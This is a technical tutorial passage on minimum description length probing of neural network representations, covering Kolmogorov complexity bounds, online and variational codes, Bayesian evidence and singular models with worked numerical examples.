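The same extra term appears when we measure information in individual strings, without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information between two strings x and y is the number of bits saved by describing them together, K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y). Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that processing x with a function g can increase its algorithmic information about y by at most K(g) plus a constant. The result builds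 on work by Leonid Levin.

The increase is possible because g can contain information about y. In an extreme case, g ignores its input and prints y, so all the information about y in its output comes from the program. In Shannon's theory, the ideal reader knows every function beforehand, so a function cannot contribute information.

Grünwald and Vitányi also connect the two theories by showing that, when a computable distribution generates the strings, their average Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy and exceeds it by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. For example, a source that always produces the same long, patternless string has zero entropy, because anyone who knows the distribution already knows the string. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is still high, because it counts the bits needed to describe the string to someone who doesn't know the distribution.

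The parity labels have zero entropy given the representation, but a receiver who doesn't know the rule needs 78 bits to decode them.

### Trained layers and practical probes

For trained layers, the inequality is usually too loose to be useful. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, which take 16 million bits at 16 bits each. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech data has 950,028 training labels with 45 possible tags, which a uniform code sends in about 5.2 million bits. If we estimate K(g) by the size of the weight file, the inequality only limits the layer's saving to about three times the length of the whole message.

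The layer's function may well have a much shorter description, but finding it is hard. Shaw and colleagues show this with transformers that have to compute the parity of a sequence of zeros and ones. They used a compiler to construct weights directly from a program, and these weights took about 870 bits to encode with a variational code. They also trained a transformer from random weights to minimise the same codelength, and its weights took about 2.8 million bits. Both networks got every training example right. On test sequences outside the training range, the constructed network's accuracy was 100 percent and the trained network's was 60.4 percent.

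The constructed weights had a far lower codelength, so the training procedure had failed to find a good solution to the training problem. But the new sequences show that the two networks compute different functions, so some of the difference in length may reflect real complexity in what the trained network learned. Either way, we can't treat the measured codelength of a layer's weights as a good estimate of K(g).

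The inequality can fail with practical probes. The proof combines the layer and the later decoder into a single decoder for the earlier layer, which works only if the agreed family contains the combination. A linear probe applied after a nonlinear layer is generally not a linear probe of that layer's input. Suppose we have a million labels for the parity of ten units. A linear probe of the original units needs about a million bits to encode them. After a layer that computes the parity, a linear probe needs little more than the description of its weights, and a simple code can describe those weights in a few dozen bits because the probe reads only one unit. The layer reduces the code length by nearly a million bits, although its function takes only about 81 bits to describe.

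A larger probe could represent the combined decoder, but training might not find it. So when the measured codelength falls sharply from one layer to the next, the later layer may be computing a simple function that the probe couldn't learn, and we can't infer that the function is complicated.

### What the length leaves out

K(f) includes the length of a program but not its running time. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt illustrates the difference with two descriptions of prime numbers, an example credited to Aaronson. If 2ᵏ − 1 is prime for some k, we can quickly write out its digits. "The next prime after 2ᵏ − 1" is nearly as short a description, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find that prime's digits in a reasonable time when k is large.

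Hewitt also considers logical formulas with n true-or-false variables, where the feature is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. An imaginary box takes a formula and prints an assignment that works, if there is one, in a code of two nonsense words. We can find the answer from the box's output by checking one assignment, but all known methods can take exponential time when given only the formula. The formula and the box's output have the same mutual information with the feature. Hewitt concludes that mutual information is a poor foundation for probing.

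The ideal description length does little better on this example, because a program that tries every assignment is only a few lines long. The rule is therefore short for both the formula and the box's output, even though with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments to try.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss a similar problem with AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself. It used no human games, and its rules and learning algorithm are easy to describe, but the resulting networks are large. A short program could in principle recreate any of their layers by repeating the training. K(g) is then small even for the entire network, so by the inequality, a deep layer can shorten the ideal description of a feature only slightly compared with the raw board position. This seems to me a serious objection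 to using the ideal length to compare layers, since the decoder for the board position would have to repeat the whole training run before computing the feature.

Pseudorandom generators, which turn a short seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses, give an even more extreme case. Cryptographers believe these generators exist but have not proved it. If a feature's labels formed such a string, the ideal description would contain only the seed and the generator. A reader with limited computing power and no access to the seed would need about one bit per label. Finzi and colleagues argue that Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures do not capture this difference because both are defined for observers with unlimited computing power.

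The length of a rule also leaves out the time needed to find it, which depends on the method and the data. Once we know the ten relevant units, computing their parity takes nine simple operations. Finding them by trying every set of ten could take up to 2.6 × 10²³ attempts. With somewhat more than 1,000 error-free labels, we can find the same units quickly by solving a system of linear equations.

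One remedy is to count only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. Shaw and colleagues use this version as a computable approximation that approaches K(f) as the limits are relaxed. The proof of the layer inequality then needs a longer time limit for the earlier layer, because its reader must run g as well as the decoder. If both readers have the same limit, the later layer can have a much shorter description than the earlier one, as it often does for real probes. Measures of usable information similarly fix the set of allowed decoders in advance.

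### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but Grünwald and Vitányi explain why this matters little for very long strings. Any Java program can run in LISP if we put a Java-to-LISP compiler in front of it, and LISP programs can run in Java the same way. A string's Kolmogorov complexity therefore differs between the two languages by at most a constant, which depends on the compilers and not on the string.

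In a probing experiment, that constant can be larger than the effect we want to measure. The parity rule for ten units is 68 bits longer than the rule for one, and a compiler takes far more than 68 bits. Grünwald warns that with small samples, the preferred hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the description language's syntax.

Even a small change in the code can alter the result. A set of ten adjacent units among 1,000 can start at any of 991 positions, so a code designed for adjacent units can identify it in about 10 bits, while a code that treats all sets of ten alike needs 78. The parties can still describe other sets if they add one bit to every message to show which code they are using. The first code is better only if related information tends to be stored in neighbouring units of the network.

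For probes, the prior over weights serves as the description language. If the prior gives short codes to probes with few nonzero weights, a feature that can be read from one unit has a short description, but after a rotation of the activations it may need a thousand weights. The rotation changes neither the mutual information nor the best possible accuracy of a linear probe. Researchers should therefore choose the prior before seeing the labels and use the same one for every layer, though the comparison will still depend on their choice. I would trust a difference between layers more if it appeared under several reasonable priors.

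The measured codelength of a probe also depends on how the probe was trained. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and a good code only has to give one of them a short description. Shaw and colleagues point out that such a code may be of little use for comparing models that weren't trained to minimise it. Ordinary training might produce a simple decoder whose weights have a long description under the code. The remedy is to include the codelength of the weights in the probe's training objective, as the variational code does.

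Two-part codes are also wasteful because the sender could transmit the same labels with many different decoders but uses only one, so the code reserves messages that the sender never uses. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that two-part codes are generally longer than the best alternatives, and that for neural networks the result also depends on how precisely the weights are stated. The online code avoids the choice of precision because the sender never transmits the weights.

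## Measuring description length by training on growing samples

The sender can leave out the probe's weights because the receiver can compute them. Both parties already have the representations, and once the receiver has decoded some labels, both have the same labelled training set. If they train the same probe on it in the same way, they get the same weights, and the sender can use that probe to encode the next labels. The online code repeats this step until the receiver has all the labels. It is also called the prequential code, short for "predictive sequential", and Donoway and colleagues trace the idea to 1984 work by the statistician Philip Dawid.

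### The procedure

1. The sender and receiver agree on a type of probe, a training procedure, a random seed and a list of block boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n.
2. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels with the uniform code, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
3. Both parties train the probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. The sender encodes the next block using this probe's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it with the same probabilities.
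5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until the receiver has all n labels.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(yᵢ|rᵢ)

where pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ labels, s runs from 1 to S − 1, and i runs over the labels in the next block, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. (The formula printed in Blier and Ollivier starts the sum at s = 0, which counts the first block twice. Their algorithm has it right.)

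The seed fixes the initial weights and every random choice during training. Without a shared seed, the two parties would compute slightly different probabilities, and the receiver could decode the wrong labels. In practice, a single researcher trains each probe once, records its loss on the next block and adds up the losses.

Voita and Titov place the first boundary at 0.1 percent of the dataset and double it ten times, adjusting one step slightly (from 3.2 to 6.25 percent) so that the last boundary falls at 100 percent. For their 950,028 part-of-speech labels, the first block has about 950 labels and the last has about 475,000. The code needs ten training runs, on samples ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent of the data. These percentages add up to about 100, so if every run makes the same number of passes over its data, all ten together take about as much computation as training one probe on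 the full dataset.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 labels for a yes-or-no feature, half of them "yes". The uniform code needs 1,000 bits. Suppose the probe's losses are as follows.

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Bits for the block | Bits above a final loss of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing (uniform code) | 1.0 | 100 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.8 | 80 | 60 |
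| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.3 | 180 | 60 |
| Total | | | 460 | 260 |

The online codelength is 460 bits. Blier and Ollivier define the compression ratio as the codelength divided by the uniform codelength, which is 0.46 here. Voita and Titov use the inverse, which is 2.17, so a higher number means better compression in their results but worse compression in Blier and Ollivier's.

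To split the total, we train one more probe, on all 1,000 labels. If its loss is 0.2 bits per label, someone who already had this probe could encode the labels in 200 bits, which is the data part. The remaining 260 bits are the model part, the extra bits needed when starting without the probe.

The saving over the uniform code is 540 bits, or 0.54 per label. The online code is a valid code for the labels, so its expected saving can't exceed the mutual information. Memorising the training labels doesn't shorten the code, because the model predicts each batch before training on it. Finzi and colleagues note that this makes the losses in an online code effectively test losses.

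### The area under the loss-data curve

A loss-data curve shows a probe's loss on new examples against the number of examples it was trained on. If the two parties retrained the probe after every label, each label would add the current loss to the codelength, so the total would be the area under the curve. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) defines the expected online codelength as this area, the sum of the probe's average losses at every sample size up to n.

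With blocks, the strips become wide rectangles. The last rectangle in the example is 600 labels wide and 0.3 bits high. A horizontal line at the final loss of 0.2 divides the whole area into the data part below and the model part above, as in the last column of the table.

The area above the line exists because the probe starts out ignorant of the rule. The parity example from earlier shows how closely this cost can match the length of a written rule. The feature was the parity of ten units among 1,000, and naming the ten units took 77.8 bits. Suppose the two parties use an ideal learner that keeps a list of all sets of ten units consistent with the labels so far, and predicts each new label by letting those sets vote. The probability it gives to the correct label is then the share of sets that survive that label. When we multiply these shares together, everything cancels except the first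 and last counts:

probability of all the labels = sets left at the end / sets at the start = 1 / C(1000, 10)

This assumes there are enough labels to rule out every set except the correct one. The codelength is the negative base-2 logarithm of 1/C(1000, 10), which is log₂ C(1000, 10), or again 77.8 bits. The sender never names the ten units, but encoding the early labels takes exactly as many bits as naming them would.

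Real probes learn less efficiently than this, and a linear probe can't learn the parity rule at all. The online code therefore measures how many bits it takes to learn a decoder with a particular training procedure, which can be much greater than the length of that decoder's shortest description.

### What the model part measures

Every bit in an online code encodes a label, so the split into two parts is an interpretation. Finzi and colleagues call it a heuristic and describe the resulting estimate of model information as crude. Yang and colleagues have since given it a firmer basis. They compare the model part with the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, using a code that gives short codewords to weights the training procedure often produces on these inputs. Under one condition, the expected model part is at least as large as this description:

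E[L_online − L_final] ≥ I(θ;Y|R)

Here L_final is the final probe's loss on all its training labels, θ stands for the probe's weights, and Y and R are the full lists of labels and representations. If training is deterministic, the right-hand side is the entropy of the weights given the representations.

Different label sequences can lead to the same weights, so the actual sequence has some probability given the weights. The condition requires the trained model to assign the actual sequence at least this probability. It fails when a model underfits, and it can also fail when a model memorises so thoroughly that its weights identify the labels. Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly, so they tested a consequence of it. Across 540 image classifiers, the model part had a correlation of about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. Among 99 classifiers trained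 on a harder dataset, three badly underfitted ones had a negative model part, so it could not be a length in those cases.

This is a limitation for probing because a linear probe will often underfit a feature that is hard to read. The total codelength is still valid in such cases, but I would not treat the model part as the size of a decoder.

The split also depends on which final loss we subtract. Voita and Titov use the cross-entropy of the probe trained on all the data, and Yang and colleagues specify its loss on the training set. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on a test set. Suppose the final probe in the worked example had overfitted, with a loss of 0.05 bits per label on the training data and 0.25 on the test data. The model part would be 410 bits using the training loss and 210 using the test loss, while the total would still be 460. Anyone comparing model parts should therefore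 state which loss they used.

### Compression of image labels

The strongest early evidence for the online code comes from Blier and Ollivier, who used it to encode the labels of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They compared the online code with the variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the weights. Their networks took the images themselves as input, so the results concern whole classifiers, not probes of a layer.

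| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Online | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Online, switching between models | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The paper gives two figures for the length of the variational code on MNIST, and the online code was less than a fifth as long by either one. On CIFAR-10, it was about half as long as the variational code. The online code needed 0.07 bits per MNIST label and 0.91 per CIFAR-10 label, compared with 3.32 for the uniform code. Writing out the weights at 32 bits each would have taken more than 8.6 million bits for the MNIST network and 428 million for the CIFAR-10 one.

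Blier and Ollivier chose the best network separately for each code. The variational code worked best with small networks, and the one chosen for CIFAR-10 classified fewer than 67 percent of the test pictures correctly. The network chosen for the online code reached 93.3 percent. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational method minimised its own objective so poorly. The optimisation may have been poor, or the family of weight distributions too simple. Voita and Titov later found that the two codes gave similar lengths for probes, and suggested that the earlier gap came from the particular variational method used. These results show that large networks can compress labels well, but they don't establish that variational codes are always worse.

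The last row of the table corrects for a weakness of the online code. A large network trained on a few dozen examples can do worse than the uniform code, and the extra bits stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network used fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but its total took about 5,000 labels to catch up. The sender can fix this by encoding each block with the model that suits it best and telling the receiver which model that is. This saved nearly 11 kilobits. Switching between versions of a single network trained for different numbers of epochs saved almost as much. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) applies the same idea to probes.

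### Choosing the blocks and the order

Block sizes usually grow by a constant factor because loss changes fastest when there is little data, which is the reason given in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). Labels late in a block are encoded with a probe trained only on earlier blocks, although a probe also trained on the preceding labels in the same block could have predicted them better. Wide blocks therefore make the codelength too long.

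For well-behaved statistical models with d parameters, learning from n examples adds about (d/2) log₂ n bits to the description length, so the excess loss after m examples is proportional to 1/m. Under that assumption, blocks that double the data each time overstate the bits added after the first block by 44 percent. Blocks that add a quarter each time overstate them by only 12 percent, but they need about three times as many training runs. When comparing layers, using the same blocks throughout matters more than making the blocks very small.

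The examples should be in random order, since a probe trained on a dataset sorted by class would be tested on each new class before training on any examples of it. The order should also be the same for every layer, so that no layer gets an easier start. Whitney and colleagues warn that the codelength can vary a lot with the order when the dataset is small, and they average over resampled datasets to reduce this variation.

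### Training the probe fairly

The receiver must be able to repeat every decision made during training, including when to stop. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) makes this possible by using only labels already sent. It uses nine blocks, starting with 64 labels, and at each stage trains on 90 percent of the labels sent so far and uses the other 10 percent to choose the settings and the stopping point. Voita and Titov instead stop training according to the loss on a separate development set of 40,117 labels, which is larger than any of the first six training sets. This assumes that the receiver already has those labels, so the resulting codelength is slightly too low, though probably by a similar amount for every layer.

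The sender may look at the next block before choosing a model for it, as long as the codelength includes the bits needed to tell the receiver which model was chosen. Perez and colleagues let the sender choose among M types of model for each block, which adds log₂ M bits per choice. With ten types and eight blocks after the first, this adds about 27 bits. Choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results, without adding these bits, understates the codelength.

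Calibration matters most in the early blocks. A probe trained on 64 examples may classify them all correctly and become far too confident, so its mistakes on the next block add many bits to the description length. The standard correction multiplies the probe's scores by a single number before the softmax, with that number fitted to labels held out from those already sent. Label smoothing, which trains the probe to leave a little probability for every label, also limits the number of bits that rare classes add.

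In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) measured how much such techniques help. Their basic online code for CIFAR-10 took 46.7 kilobits. Calibration alone reduced this to 45.9 and label smoothing alone to 46.3. Rescaling convolutional weights reduced it to 38.1, and all three together reduced it to 33.6. Regularisation that suits the full dataset may be too weak for the first blocks, so it makes sense to choose its strength again at each stage.

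### Activation scale and width

Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten doesn't change the mutual information or the predictions a linear probe can make, but it does change how the probe trains. With plain gradient descent, the probe's predictions respond to each step as though the learning rate were 100 times higher, and a penalty on large weights becomes 100 times weaker. A layer could therefore get a shorter codelength just because its scale suits the agreed training settings.

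Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the activations before training. The receiver already has all the representations, so both parties can compute the means and variances from the whole dataset without sending any bits. Researchers must still choose between one scale for the whole layer and a separate scale for each unit. Separate scales make every unit equally prominent, including units that contain mostly noise.

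Width is harder to correct for. By the formula above, learning a linear probe for a yes-or-no feature from 1,000 activations and 10,000 labels takes about 6,650 bits. Neural networks rarely satisfy the formula's assumptions, and a well-regularised probe may need far fewer bits, but irrelevant inputs do lengthen the code. Bornschein and colleagues demonstrated this with images that had a different handwritten digit in each of the red, green and blue channels, where the label was always the red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, networks given only the red channel did no better on held-out images than networks given all three, but their codelength was about 430 bits shorter. Most of the difference came from the first 2,000 or so examples.

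Whether to count the extra bits for a wider layer depends on the question. Finding a feature among thousands of activations does take more data than finding it among a few. To compare layers apart from their width, one can reduce them all to the same number of dimensions using only the representations. This reduction adds no bits to the codelength, but it may discard the feature, so the codelength is worth reporting both with and without it.

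### Repeated seeds

Perez and colleagues report the mean and standard error over five random seeds, choosing the training settings on the first seed and reusing them for the others. Voita and Titov also check five seeds. Using the shortest of the five codelengths would still give a valid code if we added the 2.3 bits needed to identify its seed, but the mean better reflects how a layer usually performs. If every layer uses the same five seeds and data orders, we can compare the layers within each run, which removes some of the shared noise.

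### Faster estimates and software

Retraining from scratch at every boundary takes little compute for small probes but a lot for large ones. Bornschein and colleagues tested a method that updates a single network continuously. For each new batch, the method first adds the loss to the codelength, then adjusts the calibration, then trains the weights. Between batches, it trains the network on older examples using "replay streams", which are pointers that read through the stored data in order and occasionally jump back to the start. This avoids keeping all the old data in memory.

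The method gave the shortest codes over a wide range of computing budgets, with codes of about 3.0 kilobits for MNIST and 31.9 kilobits for CIFAR-10. Retraining from scratch did better only on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and only with a very large budget. This is probably because networks that continue from earlier weights sometimes generalise worse than networks that start afresh.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses replay streams to probe the frozen layers of Chronos, a time-series model. It also includes a control task, on which a suitable probe should need at least about as many bits as the uniform code. Yang and colleagues keep the blocks but use 40 of them, and start each training run from the previous run's weights. This follows the loss-data curve more closely but risks the same drop in generalisation.

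Several of these groups have released software. Voita and Titov's extends an existing set of probing experiments and covers both the online and variational codes, while Perez and colleagues provide a short Python script that works with any model and dataset. Whitney and colleagues' library, Reprieve, accepts representations from any Python machine-learning library. It trains many small probes in parallel and can produce a loss-data curve in about two minutes on one graphics processor. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, released *mdl* (2023), a Python library specifically for MDL probing. Its documentation is a single line, so a new user would do well to test it first on shuffled labels. Their description length should be at least about as long as it would be under a code that uses only the overall frequency of each label.

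## Uncertainty about the decoder and its cost in bits

A set of labels can take many bits to send because the representation leaves the feature undecided, or because the receiver doesn't know how to decode the representation. In the lion example, a receiver who knows how likely a lion is when the unit is on and when it is off needs 44.55 bits for the hundred labels. Another receiver doesn't know what the unit means and treats every probability of a lion from 0 to 1 as equally likely in both cases. The code that fits these beliefs takes 50.69 bits, which is 6.14 more because this receiver doesn't know the decoder.

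With 10,000 pictures in the same proportions, the code length for the informed reader grows to 4,455 bits, but the extra bits from not knowing the decoder grow to only about 12.8. Uncertainty about the feature adds the same amount for every picture, while uncertainty about the decoder shrinks as labels arrive, so the extra bits per picture fall from 0.061 to 0.0013.

These two quantities correspond to the data part and the model part of a codelength. The match is exact only if the probe's family contains the true decoder. For example, when a linear probe fails to learn the ten-unit parity, the full bit per label is counted in the data part, even though an ideal reader would have no uncertainty.

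### The network's own confidence

An image classifier's own uncertainty is the spread of the probabilities it outputs, and neither part of a codelength measures it. Suppose a network gives "lion" a probability of 0.6 for every picture with a lion and 0.4 for every other picture. Its output entropy is always 0.97 bits, which is high for a yes-or-no label. But a probe that reads this output can learn to separate the two values perfectly, and the data part is then close to zero. A second network gives "lion" a probability of 0.99 for every picture. Its output entropy is only 0.08 bits, but the output contains no information about lions, so the data part is the full 0.8113 bits per label.

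The model part also changes with the number of labels in the probing dataset, while the frozen network's output for a given picture stays the same. If the network never learned to predict the feature, it has no output probability for that feature.

### The variational code

We can quantify uncertainty about a probe with thousands of weights using two probability distributions over those weights. The prior, α, is the one the sender and receiver agree on before seeing any labels. The other, β, describes the weights after training. It is narrow for weights that the labels constrain tightly and wide for the rest.

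If the sender states each of d weights to a precision ε, sending a particular setting θ takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵈ) bits under the prior α. This number grows without limit as ε shrinks. The bits-back argument removes this problem. Chris Wallace proposed the scheme in 1990, and its name comes from Hinton and van Camp. It assumes that the sender also has another message to deliver.

1. The sender trains the probe and obtains β.
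2. The sender uses bits of the other message, in place of coin tosses, to draw a precise θ from β. This uses up −log₂(β(θ)εᵈ) bits of that message.
3. The sender transmits θ with the code based on the prior, which takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵈ) bits.
4. The sender encodes the labels with the probabilities that the probe gives under θ.
5. The receiver decodes θ and the labels, repeats the training to obtain β, and works out which bits must have led to this choice of θ.

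The receiver now has part of the other message for free, so we subtract those bits from the cost of θ. The precision ε cancels, which leaves log₂(β(θ)/α(θ)) bits for the weights. Averaging over the possible draws gives the variational codelength:

L_var = KL(β‖α) + E_β[ −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|rᵢ) ]

The model part is the first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior to the trained distribution. The data part is the second term, the expected loss on the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Training minimises their sum.

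Suppose, for example, that the sender and receiver have agreed on a list of 1,024 decoders, and eight of them each encode the labels in 40 bits. Naming one decoder takes another 10 bits, for a total of 50. But the sender can use any of the eight, so the choice among them can carry three bits of the other message, which reduces the net description length to 47 bits.

### Why loosely determined weights are cheap

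For a single weight with a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a normal distribution after training with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

KL = log₂(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/(2 ln 2)

| Standard deviation after training | Cost of a weight with mean 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.64 bits |
| 0.1 | 2.79 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.10 bits |

Specifying a weight ten times more precisely takes about 3.3 more bits. A weight takes no bits if its distribution after training is the same as the prior, as when it multiplies a unit that is zero for every input. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, a wide distribution takes fewer bits because, in the scheme above, the sender can use many bits of the other message to choose a value, and the receiver then recovers those bits.

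Less precise weights make the predictions noisier, which lengthens the data part of the description. Hinton and van Camp therefore let training adjust the noise in each weight separately. They showed that ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, amounts to encoding all weights with equal precision, and called this "a terrible waste of bits".

Few people use the scheme to send data. *Soft Weight-Sharing for Neural Network Compression* (2017) describes it as often impractical and instead stores each weight with a limited number of bits. Voita and Titov train their variational probes with a method called Bayesian Compression, and *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that this method isn't designed to produce files as short as the divergence. That does not affect probing, which requires only the code length.

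A more serious limitation is that most implementations give each weight its own independent distribution. Independence keeps the computation manageable, but the bits-back argument doesn't require it. Suppose two units in a layer always have the same activation. Only the sum of their weights matters, so the labels might fix the sum to within 0.01 and leave the difference undetermined. Independent distributions can't represent this, so they have to fix both weights tightly, which takes about 6 bits more than a joint distribution would. In a layer with many correlated units, this restriction may account for some of the measured model part.

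### Bayesian evidence

The exact Bayesian posterior is the best possible choice of β. To see this, define the probability that a probe gives to the whole set of labels before training, averaged over the prior:

p(y|r) = ∫ p_θ(y|r) α(θ) dθ

Statisticians call this the evidence for the model. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is α(θ)p_θ(y|r)/p(y|r), and substituting it into the variational codelength gives

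L_var = −log₂ p(y|r) + KL(β‖posterior)

(Blier and Ollivier print the last two distributions in the opposite order.) The variational codelength is therefore never shorter than the Bayesian codelength, −log₂ p(y|r), and equals it only when β is the exact posterior. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, note that we usually can't compute the gap because it depends on the exact posterior, which the variational method is meant to avoid computing.

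The Bayesian codelength is also an online codelength, because the probability of all the labels is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For the lion labels, a receiver with uniform beliefs starts by predicting a lion with probability 1/2 for each state of the unit. After seeing k lions in m pictures with the unit in a given state, it predicts a lion for that state with probability (k + 1)/(m + 2). Adding up the losses gives the same 50.69 bits, whatever the order of the pictures. The two-part code from earlier, which sends the lion counts first, took 55.50 bits.

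Bayesian evidence penalises flexible probes without a separate penalty term. A probe that could fit almost any labels must spread its probability over all of them, so it gives little to the labels that occur. In the notes *Bayesian Evidence and Minimum Description Length for Probes*, osteele describes the penalty as the ratio between the volumes of weight space that are plausible before and after the labels are seen.

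Blier and Ollivier observed the effect of this penalty when they trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST digits with random labels. Ordinary training can memorise such labels, but variational training reduced the information in the weights to zero, and the codelength settled at that of the uniform code. With the true labels, the total codelength was far shorter, and about half of it was information in the weights.

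The choice of prior remains a weak point, and Shaw and colleagues call it seemingly arbitrary. Blier and Ollivier got similar results with normal priors of several widths, so they doubt that the prior explains why their variational codes were so much longer than their online ones. But they could not rule out that even the exact Bayesian codelength would have been longer than the online one.

### Probing for inductive bias

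Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose that probing should measure evidence. They treat a representation and a probe as one model, and its evidence is the probability it assigns to the labels. They define the inductive bias of a representation as the highest evidence that any probe in an agreed set achieves with it. For a probabilistic probe, they consider this equivalent to the MDL approach of Voita and Titov. The main difference from a typical probing study is that each representation gets its own best probe, instead of all representations sharing the same one.

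They tested this on 28 language tasks, with linear probes and networks of one or two hidden layers, and used the evidence to choose both the depth and the strength of weight decay. Random vectors never beat pretrained representations. For most tasks on words and on grammatical links between words, the best probe for a pretrained representation was nonlinear. For predicting tense, fastText, which builds a word's vector from its parts without using the rest of the sentence, had higher evidence than BERT, a language model that represents each word in its context. FastText also did better than BERT on every word-level task in Turkish, a language that expresses much of its grammar through word endings.

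Linear probes are less simple than their reputation suggests. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, a linear probe with weak weight decay overfitted, and its evidence fell. When Immer and colleagues used the evidence to set a separate decay strength for each weight, a large group of weights went to zero for each representation.

That last experiment fits the codelength interpretation less well, because the receiver has to know the prior in advance, and here the labels determine it. Hinton and van Camp also fitted their prior to the data and ignored the bits needed to send it, but their prior had only two adjustable numbers. With one adjustable number per weight, sending the prior may take many bits. Immer and colleagues also estimate the evidence by treating the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the best weights. Unlike the variational codelength, this estimate can err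 in either direction.

Their result on random vectors also doesn't automatically apply to the layers of an untrained network. They drew a new vector for each word in the text, so the vectors contained no information about the labels. An untrained network's layers can preserve all the information in the input, so a probe that succeeds on them hasn't necessarily overfitted.

### The price of a parameter

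We can use the lion example to check the earlier formula for well-behaved models, where learning d parameters from n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. The example has two parameters, one probability for each state of the unit, so going from 100 to 10,000 pictures should add log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The actual increase, from 6.14 to about 12.8 bits, is very close.

Blier and Ollivier list the conditions under which two-part, Bayesian and online codes all have the same total length, nH(Y|R) + (d/2) log₂ n plus a constant. These include that the data come from the model, that different parameters give different predictions, and that the prior is suitable. They add that deep networks usually meet none of the conditions.

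The formula also applies only when there are far more labels than parameters. For 1,000 parameters and 500 yes-or-no labels, it gives a learning cost of about 4,480 bits, but the sender could transmit the labels directly in 500 bits.

### Singular models

A model is singular if some changes to its weights have no effect on its predictions, or much less effect than the standard theory assumes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends MDL to such models. In its code, specifying a decoder takes −log₂ V bits, where V is the fraction of all weight settings that give nearly the same predictions as that decoder. "Nearly the same" means that the expected loss per example differs by at most about 1/n, since smaller differences are undetectable with n examples.

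In a regular model, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best weights in every direction. The region of good weights is then an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks in proportion to (1/n) to the power d/2, which gives back the standard formula. In a singular model, the region has flat valleys and shrinks more slowly, roughly as (1/n) to the power λ. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length is

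λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number that is 1 in regular models. They illustrate λ with three models that each have two weights. The regular one has λ = 1. A model in which one of the weights has no effect has λ = 1/2, and one whose valleys cross has λ = 1/4. For 1,024 examples, the leading terms are 10, 5 and 2.5 bits, although every model has d = 2.

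Neural probes are singular because they multiply weights. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the predictions. Suppose predictions depend only on the product of two weights, each between −1 and 1, and the excess loss is the square of that product. About 14 percent of all settings then have an excess loss below 1/1,024, and specifying that region takes only 2.8 bits.

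Even a linear probe can be singular. If a layer's 1,000 activations always lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, then 900 directions in weight space have no effect on the probe's output. With 10,000 labels for a yes-or-no feature, describing the probe takes about 670 bits, rather than the 6,650 obtained by counting all its parameters. A probe can therefore be much easier to learn than the layer's width suggests.

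λ also differs from d/2 in that it depends on the true distribution of the data. Learning the same probe can therefore take a different number of bits for each feature, even with the same number of labels.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, then compared that level of rounding with an estimate of λ. The relationship was close to linear over long stretches of training, with an R² of 0.98. However, the estimates of λ depend heavily on the settings used to compute them and probably differ from the true value. The result is better evidence for λ as a relative measure of complexity than for any particular number of bits.

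### Excess description length

We can avoid estimating λ by directly measuring how many extra bits learning takes. Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL) as the online codelength of n training labels minus n times the final model's test loss. EDL is the model part of the online code, calculated using the test loss. They study fine-tuning, so the learner starts as a pretrained language model rather than an untrained probe.

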